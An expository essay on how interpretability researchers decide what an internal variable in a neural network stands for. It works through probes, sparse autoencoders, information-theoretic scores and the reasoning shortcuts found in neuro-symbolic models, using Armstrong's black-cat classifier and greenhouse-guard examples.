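# Finding What an Internal Variable in a Neural Network Refers To

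## An internal variable and the things it could stand for

Interpretability research tries to explain a trained neural network by examining the quantities it computes between input and output. Researchers often find that one of these quantities rises and falls with something outside the network, such as the presence of a cat in a photograph or the truth of a sentence, and they name the quantity after that thing. The name is a claim about what the quantity refers to, and errors in it are easy to miss. If two things nearly always occur together, a quantity that follows one also follows the other, and the data fit either name.

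Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, gives a small example in *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*. Someone trains a network on pictures of black cats and white dogs, meaning to build an animal classifier. Its output is high for the cats and low for the dogs. But the output would serve equally well as a colour detector, and no picture in the training set can show whether it tracks species or colour. Armstrong holds that the question "has no real meaning in the training environment". That is a little too strong, because once training has stopped, the weights fix what the network would do with a white cat, even though the training pictures don't reveal it.

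An internal variable is any quantity that one can read from a network's workings, including this network's output. When somebody takes the variable to stand for something outside the network, the variable is a symbol and the thing it stands for is its referent. The candidate referents here are "cat" and "black". They are near-synonymous because they differ in meaning but coincide in every case on hand. A white cat or a black dog would be a conflict case, an input on which they take different values. Anyone who claims that a variable tracks cats also assumes, usually without saying so, a range of situations in which the claim should hold, called its environment set. Armstrong introduces this set because of how disputes about understanding tend to run. One side claims that a variable stands for some thing, and the other side produces a situation in which the two don't match and treats the error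 as proof that the system never really understood the thing.

### What researchers read inside a network

Each layer of a network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and a neuron's value is one entry in that list. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recounts that early work on image classifiers suggested single neurons may encode attributes such as red or vertical edge. As networks grew, researchers came to doubt this simple mapping, and many now suppose that information is encoded along directions that involve many neurons. A direction is a vector in the space of all possible activations, and the corresponding internal variable is the position of the current activations along that vector.

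Researchers call this idea the linear representation hypothesis, and *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) states it as a formula. If an input involves the concepts C₁ to Cₙ, each concept has its own vector cᵢ, and the activations are the sum h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. The formula shows why black cats are a problem. If blackness and cats always occur together, the sum always includes both of their vectors, and an observer can't work out how to separate the two, however much of this data they have.

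A probe is a small model, usually linear, trained to read a property from the activations. The philosopher Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the usual method with cats. Researchers collect the activations that pictures of cats and other pictures produce, then fit a classifier to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe computes a score s = w·h + b, and fitting it means choosing the vector w and the constant b, so w is itself a direction. If the classifier does very well, people say that this part of the network represents "cat". Chalmers also relays the standard objection that correlations are easy to find. The classifier could have done just as well by detecting anything that reliably accompanies cats in the probing data.

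Sparse autoencoders are trained without labels. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes the usual design. An encoder turns the activations a into a new list of numbers, f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc), where σ is typically a function that sets negative entries to zero, and a decoder approximates the original activations as â = W_dec f + b_dec. Training lowers the reconstruction error ‖a − â‖² and pushes most entries of f to zero, either through a penalty or by keeping only the largest few. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, will correspond to one concept. A person then names each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. With a probe, a person also supplies the name, but does so before the direction is found. Neither method checks the name against near-synonyms.

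### The symbol grounding problem and a narrower question

The worry that meanings come from the observer is older than these methods. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how the meaning of a symbol could belong to the system that uses it, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language with only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry would lead only to more symbols. He proposed connecting the elementary symbols to the senses through detectors that pick out the members of a category, and he thought neural networks were a natural candidate for learning such detectors.

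Mollo and Millière (2023) examine the grounding problem for large language models, which compute over vectors rather than symbols and learn language from text alone. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, still consider the problem open and propose treating grounding as a matter of degree, relative to a stated context and set of disturbances.

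Harnad asked how a symbol can mean anything at all. The black cats raise the narrower question of which of several things a variable stands for, given that it tracks something in the world. Solving Harnad's problem can leave this one open. His proposed detectors learn to distinguish members of a category from the confusable alternatives in their training, which he says resolves the confusion only provisionally. A detector trained only on black cats and white dogs fits this description. It has a causal link to real animals, but nobody could yet say whether it detects cats or blackness.

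Harnad comes close to the narrower question in a footnote about gold, an example borrowed from the philosopher Saul Kripke. People use the word "gold" for a shiny yellow metal, then discover fool's gold, which passes every sensory test they had been using. Harnad is confident that "gold" would still be the right word for what they had been trying to pick out all along, even if every earlier specimen had been fool's gold. This is plausible for people, who have intentions about their words, but it is much less clear what the equivalent target would be for a classifier.

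In a later essay, *syntax semantics and symbol grounding simplified*, Armstrong treats working out what another agent's symbols refer to as a messy empirical job. He sees it as more like judging what a colleague knows and tends to get wrong than settling a point of philosophy.

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the internal state that represents something, such as a neuron's value or a position along a direction, and the content is what that state represents. Williams and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both, so that it sometimes means a direction in activation space and sometimes the Golden Gate Bridge. Confusing the two does harm because a researcher can be right about the vehicle and wrong about the content. For instance, she may have found a direction that the network does use but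 labeled it with a near-synonym of what it represents. A more precise map of the vehicles will not by itself explain what makes a representation stand for "*cats* rather than *dogs* or *cat-shaped things*", as they put it, because that is a question about content.

### Three kinds of near-synonymy

When two interpretations of a variable fit equally well, how hard it is to choose between them depends on how widely they coincide. "Black" and "cat" coincide only in the training data. White cats are common elsewhere, so photographs of them can easily settle which interpretation is right. *syntax semantics and symbol grounding simplified* has a subtler case of the same kind, in which an agent has only ever seen white rabbits. One of its symbols may mean "white rabbit", or it may mean "rabbit" while the agent also believes that all rabbits are white. Both possibilities lead to the same behaviour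 until the agent meets a brown rabbit.

Other pairs of candidates apply to the same things in every ordinary situation. "Cat" and "animal born to a cat" pick out the same creatures today, and would differ only if somebody grew a kitten in an artificial womb. A tester has to construct a conflict case for such a pair, and the result is hard to interpret. The network's response might show what the variable stood for all along, or only how the variable happens to extend to an input unlike any in its history. Which pairs belong in this group changes with what people know. "Gold" and "shiny yellow metal that looks just like gold" coincided in every ordinary situation until somebody came across fool's gold.

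Some candidates can't be separated by any possible observation. A triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles, so no picture could show one property without the other. Quine's "gavagai", a word that might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", is a philosophical example of the same problem. Armstrong says that such candidates mean the same thing. One could still ask whether the network uses sides or angles to compute the variable, but that question is about the rest of the network, and no choice of picture will settle it.

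### Where a tie comes from

A network and the person who studies it learn from different data, and either set can contain the tie.

If nothing in the network's own training data rewarded it for telling cats from black things, it may hold one fused variable, with no separate "cat" variable to find. But it may instead represent one property more strongly than the other. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers on synthetic pictures in which shape and colour each predicted the label perfectly. They then froze the networks and fitted linear decoders to their layers to test how well each property could be recovered. In AlexNet, an older image-recognition design, the decoders recovered colour almost perfectly and shape considerably less well. At two layers, shape was harder to recover than from an untrained network. When the pair was shape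 and texture, shape was easier to recover. In both cases, the property that was easier to decode before training was also easier to decode afterwards. On this evidence, the black-cat network is more likely to be a colour detector than an even blend.

The small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) received four input properties, grouped in two pairs, and had only two hidden dimensions to represent them. The properties in a pair were always present or absent together, yet the networks still tended to give them separate, perpendicular directions. The link between them was looser than Armstrong's, because the two properties were zero on the same inputs but could differ in size when present. This gave the networks some difference to learn from.

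The correlation can also be in the researcher's probing data, even though the network has seen plenty of white cats and represents the two properties separately. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) created this situation in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated about 382,000 sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain, and kept the weights of two language models fixed. Then they oversampled sentences that paired two labels, such as positive sentiment and science, and trained probes and sparse autoencoders on the resulting data. The probes' scores tracked the true labels steadily up to a correlation of 0.5 and less well beyond it. Mueller and colleagues note that no method can be expected to separate completely correlated concepts without a further assumption, though in theory a couple of examples in which one appears without the other are enough. One type of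 autoencoder, which learns from the differences between paired inputs, performed steadily even at complete correlation, as the theory behind it predicts.

A probe's accuracy does not reveal such a mixture, as *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows with a simple example. Let T be the property that the probe is meant to measure and N a nuisance attribute, a different property that may be correlated with T. Both take the value 0 or 1. One score is s₁ = T, and another is s₂ = T + αN, where 0 < α < 1. When T is 1, s₂ is at least 1, and when T is 0, s₂ is at most α. Both scores therefore rank every positive example above every negative one, which gives them a perfect 1 on AUROC, a common measure of how well a score ranks examples. But s₂ also changes with N when T is fixed.

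Probes on real language models resemble s₂. Klein fitted probes and similar readouts to texts in which T and N agreed nine times in ten. In one setting, the texts were restaurant reviews, T was the diner's opinion of the service, and N was the diner's opinion of the food. Many of the readouts for Qwen2.5-7B were about equally accurate. For those statistically equivalent to the best, rewriting only what the review said about the food moved the "service" score by 54 to 83 per cent of the distance between good and bad service.

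Product reviews supply the clearest evidence that probing data can make a probe respond to a correlated feature. Reviewers refer to themselves about as often when they are pleased as when they are not, so the first person has no natural link with sentiment. Klein sampled the training texts to create a correlation between the two. Adding or removing a first-person reference then shifted the sentiment scores by a median of 12 to 17 per cent of the distance between the classes. The shift was 5 to 6 per cent for negation, which is naturally correlated with bad reviews. When Klein trained on texts without the correlation, most of the net shift disappeared, but some remained in the restaurant reviews. There the models' own directions for food and service are close together, with a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83, where 1 would mean the same direction, so part of that mixture probably comes from the network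 rather than the probe.

Sparse autoencoders can also blend variables, even though they are trained without labels. Chanin and colleagues built artificial activations from two perpendicular directions, with the second active only when the first was. An autoencoder with a single feature learned a mixture that lined up with the second direction about a quarter as well as with the first. Mixing lowered its reconstruction error. When the two directions were merely correlated and the autoencoder had room for both, it learned them separately. In Gemma-2-2B, a real language model, the blending decreased as the autoencoders grew from 128 features to 65,536, but never reached zero.

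An observer can also use one name for two of the agent's symbols without predicting any less accurately. In Armstrong's example, an agent feels fear and disgust together only when it is cold. An observer who treats the combination as one variable, "cold", will predict the temperature correctly, even though the agent has no such symbol.

The fix depends on whether the two properties are tied together in the probing data or in the network itself. If they are tied in the data, the researcher can add white cats and refit the probe without changing the network. If the network has fused the two properties, a new probe cannot recover a distinction the network does not represent, and the white cats will only show how the fused variable responds to them.

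## Measuring how well an internal variable tracks an external one

When two candidate referents differ on some inputs, a researcher can ask which one fits the internal variable better. Armstrong's standard in *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* is that an internal variable X in an agent is a symbol for an external variable x over a set of environments E if and only if knowing X allows one to predict x well within E. An "agent" here is anything with internal variables, including a thermostat. An outside observer makes the prediction by reading X and guessing x, so it doesn't matter how X arose or what the agent does with it.

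By this definition, a variable can be a good symbol in one range of situations and a bad one in another. The philosopher John Searle argued that a thermostat has no beliefs about temperature. Armstrong's explanation is that the thermostat's variable tracks temperature closely in a laboratory but poorly in general. If somebody leaves the thermometer in the sun or replaces the wire connecting it to the thermostat, the variable stops tracking the temperature.

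### Entropy and mutual information

To measure how well X predicts x, Armstrong suggests two quantities from information theory, mutual information and conditional entropy. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, define both, starting from entropy, which measures uncertainty:

H(x) = −Σᵢ p(xᵢ) log₂ p(xᵢ)

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability that x takes its i-th value, and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(x|X) is the uncertainty about x that remains, on average, once the observer has read X. Mutual information is the difference that reading X makes:

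I(X;x) = H(x) − H(x|X)

Mutual information is zero when the two variables are statistically independent. It is also symmetric, so X carries as much information about x as x does about X.

Armstrong mentions high mutual information and low conditional entropy as if either would do, but they can give different results when x seldom changes. Suppose a burglar visits a building one night in a hundred. The entropy of "there is a burglar tonight" is then only about 0.08 bit, and the conditional entropy can't be higher than that whatever the alarm does. Even an alarm with a dead battery would look like an excellent symbol for burglars if judged by conditional entropy, because an observer who always guesses "no burglar" is nearly always right. Its mutual information with burglars is zero, as it should be.

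Mutual information has the opposite weakness when x has many values. An internal variable can share several bits with the exact temperature and still leave most of the uncertainty about it. Pohl and colleagues therefore divide mutual information by the entropy of the external variable. They call the result, I(X;x)/H(x), sensitivity. It ranges from 0 for the dead alarm to 1 for an internal variable that completely determines x.

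### The cats and dogs, in bits

Suppose the output of the black-cat network is either on or off. The first environment set holds equal numbers of black cats and white dogs, and the output is on for every cat and off for every dog. Before reading the output, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the species. Afterwards she has none, so I(X;cat) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The same calculation gives 1 bit for "black".

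Now add white cats and black dogs until all four kinds are equally common. Suppose that the output is on for all of the black cats, 80 per cent of the black dogs, 20 per cent of the white cats and none of the white dogs. (A trained classifier normally gives the same output each time it receives the same picture, so these rates reflect differences between one white cat and another, not chance inside the network.)

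The output is on for 90 per cent of the black animals and 10 per cent of the white ones. An observer who sees it on can be 90 per cent sure that the animal is black, and one who sees it off can be 90 per cent sure that the animal is white. The uncertainty that remains about colour is

H(black|X) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bit

so I(X;black) ≈ 0.53 bit. For species, the output is on for 60 per cent of the cats and 40 per cent of the dogs. That leaves about 0.97 bit of uncertainty, and I(X;cat) ≈ 0.03 bit. The tie is gone, and "black" is much the better name.

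The output doesn't track colour alone, however. Among white animals, it is sometimes on for cats but never for dogs, so species makes some difference even when colour stays the same. Conditional mutual information measures this difference. Once the observer knows the colour, the output still gives her about 0.11 bit of information about species, whereas a pure colour detector would give none. If she knows the species instead, the output gives her about 0.61 bit about colour.

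Pohl and colleagues recommend the same check for brain recordings, for instance to tell whether a neural response represents the ripeness of apples or only their colour. But conditioning can't replace conflict cases. If the data contain only black cats and white dogs, colour determines species. No uncertainty about species then remains for the output to reduce, so the conditional sensitivity is zero divided by zero.

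The mutual information score also favors detailed candidates, because a more detailed variable can never score lower than a coarser version of itself. For example, the output shares about 0.64 bit with the variable "which of the four kinds of animal this is", more than with "black", even though the output doesn't always identify the kind. Sensitivity corrects for this here because it divides the score by the external variable's entropy. The four-way variable has 2 bits of entropy, so its sensitivity is 0.32, compared with 0.53 for "black".

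The scores are also harder to compute from real activations. Calculating entropy generally requires a full probability distribution, which is difficult to estimate for continuous quantities or long lists of them. Researchers often sort the values into a few bins, but Pohl and colleagues caution that binning introduces its own biases.

### Five ways to guard a greenhouse

Armstrong came to think that detecting an intruder illustrates his definition better than temperature does. The external variable x is whether there is a human in a greenhouse that was empty to begin with. Five "agents" each have an internal variable that is supposed to follow it:

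- an alarm that goes off when the opening of the door breaks an electric circuit
- a camera that reacts to anything of roughly human size and temperature
- a motivated guard who looks in from time to time
- a resourceful person with plenty of time and money who does nothing but watch for intruders
- a superintelligent robot with the same task

A naive burglar who walks in through the door will set off both alarms, and the others will detect him. In that narrow set of environments, all five variables are good symbols for an intruder.

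The door alarm is the easiest to defeat, since a burglar can climb through a window. Wind can also open the door and set it off. Consider four equally common kinds of night: a burglar enters by the door, a burglar enters by a window, the wind opens the door, or nothing happens. The alarm sounds on the first and third. A burglar is present on half of the nights when it sounds and half of the nights when it doesn't, so the alarm carries no information about burglars, but it carries one full bit about whether the circuit is broken. If intruders used only the door and the wind never opened it, an intruder and a broken circuit would almost always occur together. The nights with window entries or wind show that the alarm tracks the circuit.

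Deceiving the camera takes more preparation. A burglar could spray the lens with paint that blocks infrared, and a bear might set it off by mistake. The guard is harder still to fool, although Armstrong thinks making him see a nonexistent intruder would be easier than hiding a real one. The resourceful person can add alarms, cameras and even crowds of onlookers. The environment set widens along this list largely because the later entries are better able to notice interference and correct for it. A person who finds the lens painted over will go and look inside, whereas the camera has no other source of evidence.

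The expected order has exceptions at every step. A burglar who paints over the lens and then uses the door will trip the simple alarm but escape the camera. Someone disguised as a table might fool the guard but not the heat detector. Even the robot must fail somewhere, because for any computable agent one can construct a very complicated environment in which its variable is wrong and the cruder ones happen to be right. The sets of environments are therefore not strictly nested, and calling the robot's set "larger" requires deciding how much each environment counts. Armstrong would give more weight to simple environments and to those that fit what people believe about the world, and he would bet that the five then come out in the expected order.

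Armstrong's comparison with the circuit can be extended. By the data processing inequality, mutual information never rises along a causal chain. If a burglar can affect the alarm only by breaking the circuit, the alarm can't carry more information about burglars than about the circuit. The same reasoning applies to the guard. Burglars affect his beliefs through his sensory input, such as light and sound, so his internal variable must carry at least as much information about that whole input as about burglars. Judged by raw mutual information, then, he detects patterns of light and sound. Avoiding this conclusion requires restricting which external variables count as candidates.

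### Where the two variables come from

The definition takes X and x as given. *Finding the variables*, Armstrong's 2019 follow-up, considers the case where someone has to choose them.

The choice of external variable is far too free. Suppose a waterfall near the greenhouse passes through a huge variety of states. An observer could list every state it was in while the guard believed there was an intruder, and every state it was in while he didn't, then define a variable that is 1 for the first list and 0 for the second. The guard's belief predicts this variable perfectly over the period recorded, but he is clearly not representing the waterfall. The match is guaranteed because the observer used his beliefs to define the variable. This argument is a variant of one by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

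To fix this, Armstrong requires x to have a simple definition that makes sense without reference to X. "Intruder", "black" and "broken circuit" all meet both conditions. The waterfall variable fails both, and "whatever turns the network's output on" fails the second. The requirement also helps with the guard and the light. The patterns of light and sound that make him believe in an intruder have little in common except that intruders usually cause them, so it would be hard to describe them simply without mentioning intruders or the guard. The requirement doesn't help with the door alarm, since a broken circuit is simple to define. Armstrong does allow some slightly odd candidates where they are useful. If a person is looking for swans, it may be worth testing "white swan" as well as "swan", to find out whether they count black swans.

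Correlation is also not enough to identify the internal variable, X. A superintelligence with access to everything a person senses could estimate the temperature from those data far better than the person's own feeling that it is rather hot. Its estimate is a function of the person's internal state, so it would count as an internal variable, and it would correlate with temperature better than anything the person actually uses. Armstrong concludes that X must be chosen on some other basis. In an ordinary computer program, X can be a variable that the programmer named. In a person, it might be the brain activity that occurs when somebody asks "are you feeling hot?" and the person answers yes. A trained person's estimate of temperature is also acceptable, since she has conscious access to it and can write it down.

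Armstrong thinks his method suits investigation, where somebody has picked both variables on other grounds and wants to know how well they correlate. He says that "it all falls apart" if one adjusts either variable to raise the correlation. This warning is serious for interpretability because hidden layers have no named variables. Fitting a probe adjusts the internal variable X in this way, and naming an autoencoder's feature after the inputs that activate it adjusts the external variable x.

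Using only linear probes limits how much the observer can contribute to the result. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what several disciplines mean by representation, uses the eye to show why this matters. The signals that leave the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but only a complicated decoder could extract it. If any decoder were allowed, the retina would count as representing cats. A linear probe can do much less of the decoding itself, but it still has one adjustable weight for each activation, often thousands of them. A high score for a probe is therefore weaker evidence about the network than the same score for a single neuron that a researcher chose beforehand.

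### The mix of cases

Calculating mutual information requires a probability for each possible situation, because Shannon's measure of information is defined in terms of a probability distribution over events (Isaac, 2018). Two researchers who agree on which situations belong to E can still get different scores if they assume different frequencies.

The cat network shows how large the effect can be when only the share of conflict cases among the pictures changes and the network treats each kind of animal as before. The conflict cases are white cats and black dogs in equal numbers, and the remaining pictures are black cats and white dogs, also in equal numbers.

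| Share of conflict cases | I(X;black), bits | I(X;cat), bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| 100% | 0.28 | 0.28 |

When white cats make up 1 per cent of the pictures, "cat" looks like an excellent description of the output, even though the output is off for four out of five white cats. In a sample of a thousand pictures, the two candidate descriptions would differ on only about ten.

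The last row shows that the two candidates tie again if we test only on conflict cases. Every picture then shows a white cat or a black dog, so "black" and "cat" are perfect opposites. Whatever predicts one also predicts the other, and mutual information ignores the direction of a relationship. The response rates do distinguish the candidates, because the output is on for 80 per cent of the black dogs and 20 per cent of the white cats, which clearly favours "black". It is therefore worth reporting the response to each kind of input alongside any single score.

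The right mix depends on the claim. Somebody sorting photographs from a shelter where nearly all the cats are black and nearly all the dogs are white can use the 1 per cent row and call the output a cat detector, at least for that purpose. A balanced set is more informative about what the output responds to. But Pohl and colleagues note that every such measurement is conditional on the experimental setup. A controlled experiment, such as one with a balanced set, can introduce a dependence that doesn't exist elsewhere or hide one that does.

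In the greenhouse example, the mix of door and window entries may not be stable. A burglar who learns that the alarm is on the door will choose the window, so the frequency of window entries depends on where the alarm is. A score averaged over past nights would then be a poor guide to the next night.

Widening E can also bring in cases where x has no clear value. Armstrong advises checking for this before blaming the agent. For example, if someone is leaning through the greenhouse window with one arm inside, a guard may understand perfectly well what an intruder is and still give no clear answer about whether this person is one.

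### What counts as a mistake

People who say that a network represents something usually also want to be able to say that it sometimes misrepresents that thing. Armstrong's definition allows X and x to disagree, since it requires only that X predict x well. But it is hard to decide which disagreements are errors in the variable. When a black dog turns the output on, the output is wrong if it stands for "cat" but correct if it stands for "black".

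Baker and colleagues find this problem in every account that equates representation with carrying information. People sometimes see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose a brain area responds to such an outlet exactly as it does to a face. The brain seems to have misrepresented the outlet, but the response carries reliable information about "face or face-like object", and if that is what it represents, it is correct. Their other example is a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. At first she reaches to the left for things on her right, even though her visual system carries as much information about where things are as anyone else's. Something other than the amount of information must therefore make this a misrepresentation.

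In *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), Usher tries to use the statistics themselves to determine what counts as an error. On his account, a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, as measured by mutual information, rather than whatever caused it on a given occasion. Applied to the balanced set of animals, with "black" and "cat" as the only candidates, this selects "black", so the output is wrong about the white cats that turn it on and the black dogs that don't. This improves on treating every cause as part of the content. But adding "whatever turns the output on" as a third candidate changes the result, because that candidate scores a full bit and leaves no errors. The approach therefore needs limits on the candidates, much as Armstrong's does, and the mix of cases can also change its ranking.

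Harding's proposed test for representation in language models requires that a pattern of activations be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property in question. She reasons that representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation should explain its failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the requirement on the grounds that neither explains anything alone. Even if that is right, anyone who uses an internal variable as a detector needs a standard of correctness to know which of its responses to distrust. Some philosophers base this standard on the variable's function, meaning what it is supposed to do, which correlation alone can't establish.

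### A variable that only the observer has

For the agent that feels fear and disgust together only in the cold, the observer's single variable "cold", which combines the two, can easily outscore both of the agent's real variables. Suppose fear and disgust are each present half of the time, independently of each other, and it is cold exactly when both are present. The entropy of "it is cold" is then about 0.81 bits. The agent's fear and disgust each carry 0.31 bits about the cold, while the observer's combination carries all 0.81 and is therefore a perfect symbol for cold by the definition.

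Armstrong accepts this result. In *syntax semantics and symbol grounding simplified*, he restates grounding as a relation between two agents, A and B, where B is trying to interpret A. B estimates one of A's symbols and counts it as perfectly grounded if, whatever B has observed, B gives each value of the estimated symbol the same probability as it gives the same value of some variable of its own. Armstrong regards this as too strict for practical use. If the symbol were A's count of the people in a room, B would have to trust that count even when B was in the room and A was not. Both probabilities are B's, and Armstrong says that B could be "utterly wrong about everything about A's internals" and still find A's symbols perfectly grounded.

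Someone who only wants to know the temperature can rely on the observer's "cold" variable, whether or not the agent itself uses that variable. The distinction matters a good deal to someone who wants to know how the agent works. If she expects the agent to have a single state for cold, she might try to remove it and find that she has also removed the agent's fear of snakes.

A linear probe can produce the same illusion by adding two quantities that the network computes separately and never combines. The probe will predict well, and nothing in its accuracy indicates that the network doesn't use the sum. Pohl and colleagues make the same point about the brain, where measures of information alone can't show that later processes use a signal, because that is a causal claim.

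## Why training can leave several referents possible

Armstrong was most comfortable with an internal variable picked in advance, such as one that a programmer had named. Engineers build some neural networks with such variables. They decide that one variable should stand for "pedestrian" and another for "red light", write rules that use those names, and train the network until it makes the right decisions. Even in these networks, a variable's name is often an unreliable guide to what the variable refers to.

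*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory of these failures, which researchers call reasoning shortcuts. A network has learned a reasoning shortcut when its answers are right and obey its rules, but its named variables stand for the wrong things. Because the designers write down the intended referents, "wrong" has an exact meaning here, and researchers can count the alternatives that training leaves open.

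### Named concepts and fixed rules

These networks belong to neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical reasoning. They have two parts. The concept extractor f is a neural network that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and gives a probability to every combination c of concept values. The inference layer β then applies fixed rules to the concepts to produce a label y. In a well-known design called DeepProbLog, the probability of a label is the total probability of all the combinations that lead to it:

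p(y|x) = Σ f(x)_c, summed over every c for which β(c) = y

For example, suppose the rule is to stop for a pedestrian or a red light, and the extractor assigns independent probabilities of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian. The probability of "stop" is then 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92.

The training data usually contain only inputs and labels, because annotating every concept is expensive. Training adjusts the extractor to make the correct labels as probable as possible, while the rules stay fixed.

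The theory assumes that a true extractor f* and true rules β* generated the data, and that the input affects the label only through the true concepts. With unlimited data, a network attains the maximum likelihood if and only if

β(f(x)) = β*(f*(x)) for almost every input x that can occur.

This condition constrains the labels but doesn't require f to equal f*. When β* is not injective, it sends at least two different concept combinations to the same label. Replacing one of these combinations with the other wherever the true extractor outputs it gives a different extractor with exactly the same likelihood. The true extractor is then not identifiable, meaning that the data and the assumptions don't single it out.

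The result holds even with infinite data, no noise and correct rules. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023), an early paper on the subject, had already concluded that labels alone cannot identify the correct concepts in general.

The proof lets the extractor be any function of the input, but a designer can restrict it. It also shows only that a wrong extractor is available, not that training will produce one.

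### Sixty ways to read four digits

A standard test in this field uses pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The label is the sum of the two digits, and the rule of addition is built in. Marconato and colleagues consider a training set of two examples: a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. The extractor applies the same function to each image separately and assigns it a digit from 0 to 9.

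Let a₄ be the digit that the extractor assigns to pictures of a 4, and so on. The labels require only that

a₄ + a₅ = 9 and a₃ + a₂ = 5.

Ten pairs of digits satisfy the first equation and six satisfy the second, so 10 × 6 = 60 mappings fit the data perfectly. One is the intended mapping. Another maps every 2 to 4, every 3 to 1, every 4 to 3 and every 5 to 6.

A million more pictures of the same two pairs, in every style of handwriting, would leave all 60 in place. So would a 5 followed by a 4, since the order doesn't affect the sum. A new combination does help. If a 4 and a 3 appear with the label 7, the two equations are no longer separate. Choosing a₃ now fixes everything else:

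a₂ = 5 − a₃, a₄ = 7 − a₃, a₅ = 2 + a₃

Since a₃ can be any integer from 0 to 5, six mappings remain. Adding a pair of 4s labeled 8 to the training data gives 2a₄ = 8, which leaves only the intended mapping. Marconato and colleagues eliminate the shortcuts in the same way with two other pairs.

The pair of 4s is decisive because the same unknown occurs twice. A theorem by Wang and colleagues, which the review restates, generalises this. It assumes that the same function classifies every image, that inputs are drawn independently, and that two copies of a digit always give a different label from two copies of any other digit. Addition meets the last condition because 2a is different for every a. Under these assumptions, the concept error approaches zero as the label error does. The guarantee is loose, because for two digits the bound on the concept error shrinks only with the square root of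 the label error. A label error of 1 per cent therefore allows a concept error of up to 10 per cent times a constant.

All of this assumes that the extractor reads each image separately. If it used both images to assign each digit, it might read a 4 differently depending on the other image. Each pair could then be solved independently of the others, and the four training pairs would allow 10 × 6 × 8 × 9 = 4,320 solutions. Training on more combinations would increase the count.

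### Pedestrians and red lights

For the digit network, as for the classifier trained on black cats and white dogs, the missing evidence is a kind of input that the training set happens to lack. The driving example is different. It comes from a simplified version of BDD-OIA, a collection of dashboard-camera pictures labeled with the actions a car may take. Under the rule, the car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light.

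A network could have a "pedestrian" variable that responds to red lights and a "red light" variable that responds to pedestrians. For a picture of a pedestrian crossing at a green light, the "red light" variable turns on, the "pedestrian" variable stays off, and the network stops. For a picture of a red light and an empty road, only the "pedestrian" variable turns on, and the network again stops. It gives the right answer whether the pedestrian, the red light, both or neither are present.

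Those two pictures are conflict cases, and a training set can contain thousands of them without ruling out either candidate. Pedestrians and red lights often appear without each other, but both remain candidates because the correct label is the same for both. Training can therefore leave a referent open in two ways. The inputs may never separate the candidates, or they may separate them while the correct output stays the same. More varied pictures fix only the first problem.

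The swap is harmless if the car's owner cares only that it stops at the right times under this rule. It causes problems when someone relies on the variables' names. Marconato and colleagues imagine moving the trained extractor to an autonomous ambulance, with a new rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would then drive on when there are people in the road. Explanations would also be wrong, because the reason given for stopping for a pedestrian would be a red light that isn't there. An engineer using formal verification could prove that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true, but this would only show that it stops at red lights.

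### Counting the mappings

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general formula. Let g be a combination of true concept values, and let α be a mapping that sends each g to the combination that the network reports. The number of deterministic shortcuts, those in which each true combination always receives the same reading, is

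N = Σ_α 1[β*(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the training data] − 1

The sum runs over every mapping that the extractor can learn. The bracket is 1 if the mapping gives the right label for all the combinations that occur in training, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting 1 removes the intended mapping from the count. The formula assumes that each input has definite concept values and that each combination of values has a single correct label. For the two original digit pairs, N is 59, ignoring the six digits that never appear. The training data do not constrain how the network would read those six digits.

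When the training data include every combination of concepts and the extractor can learn any mapping, it can map each combination to any other with the same label. A label shared by M combinations therefore contributes a factor of Mᴹ to the number of possible mappings. In the driving example, three combinations mean "stop" (pedestrian only, red light only, both) and one means "go", which gives 3³ × 1¹ = 27 mappings, 26 of which are shortcuts. If going also requires a green light, seven of the eight combinations of three concepts mean "stop", and the number of mappings rises to 7⁷ = 823,543.

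N measures how much the labels leave open, not how likely training is to go wrong. Most of those 823,543 mappings are bizarre, and a network trained by gradual adjustment would probably never learn them. But one can compute N before training. N is also the same for every design that applies the rules correctly, so a deterministic shortcut in DeepProbLog is also one in its competitors.

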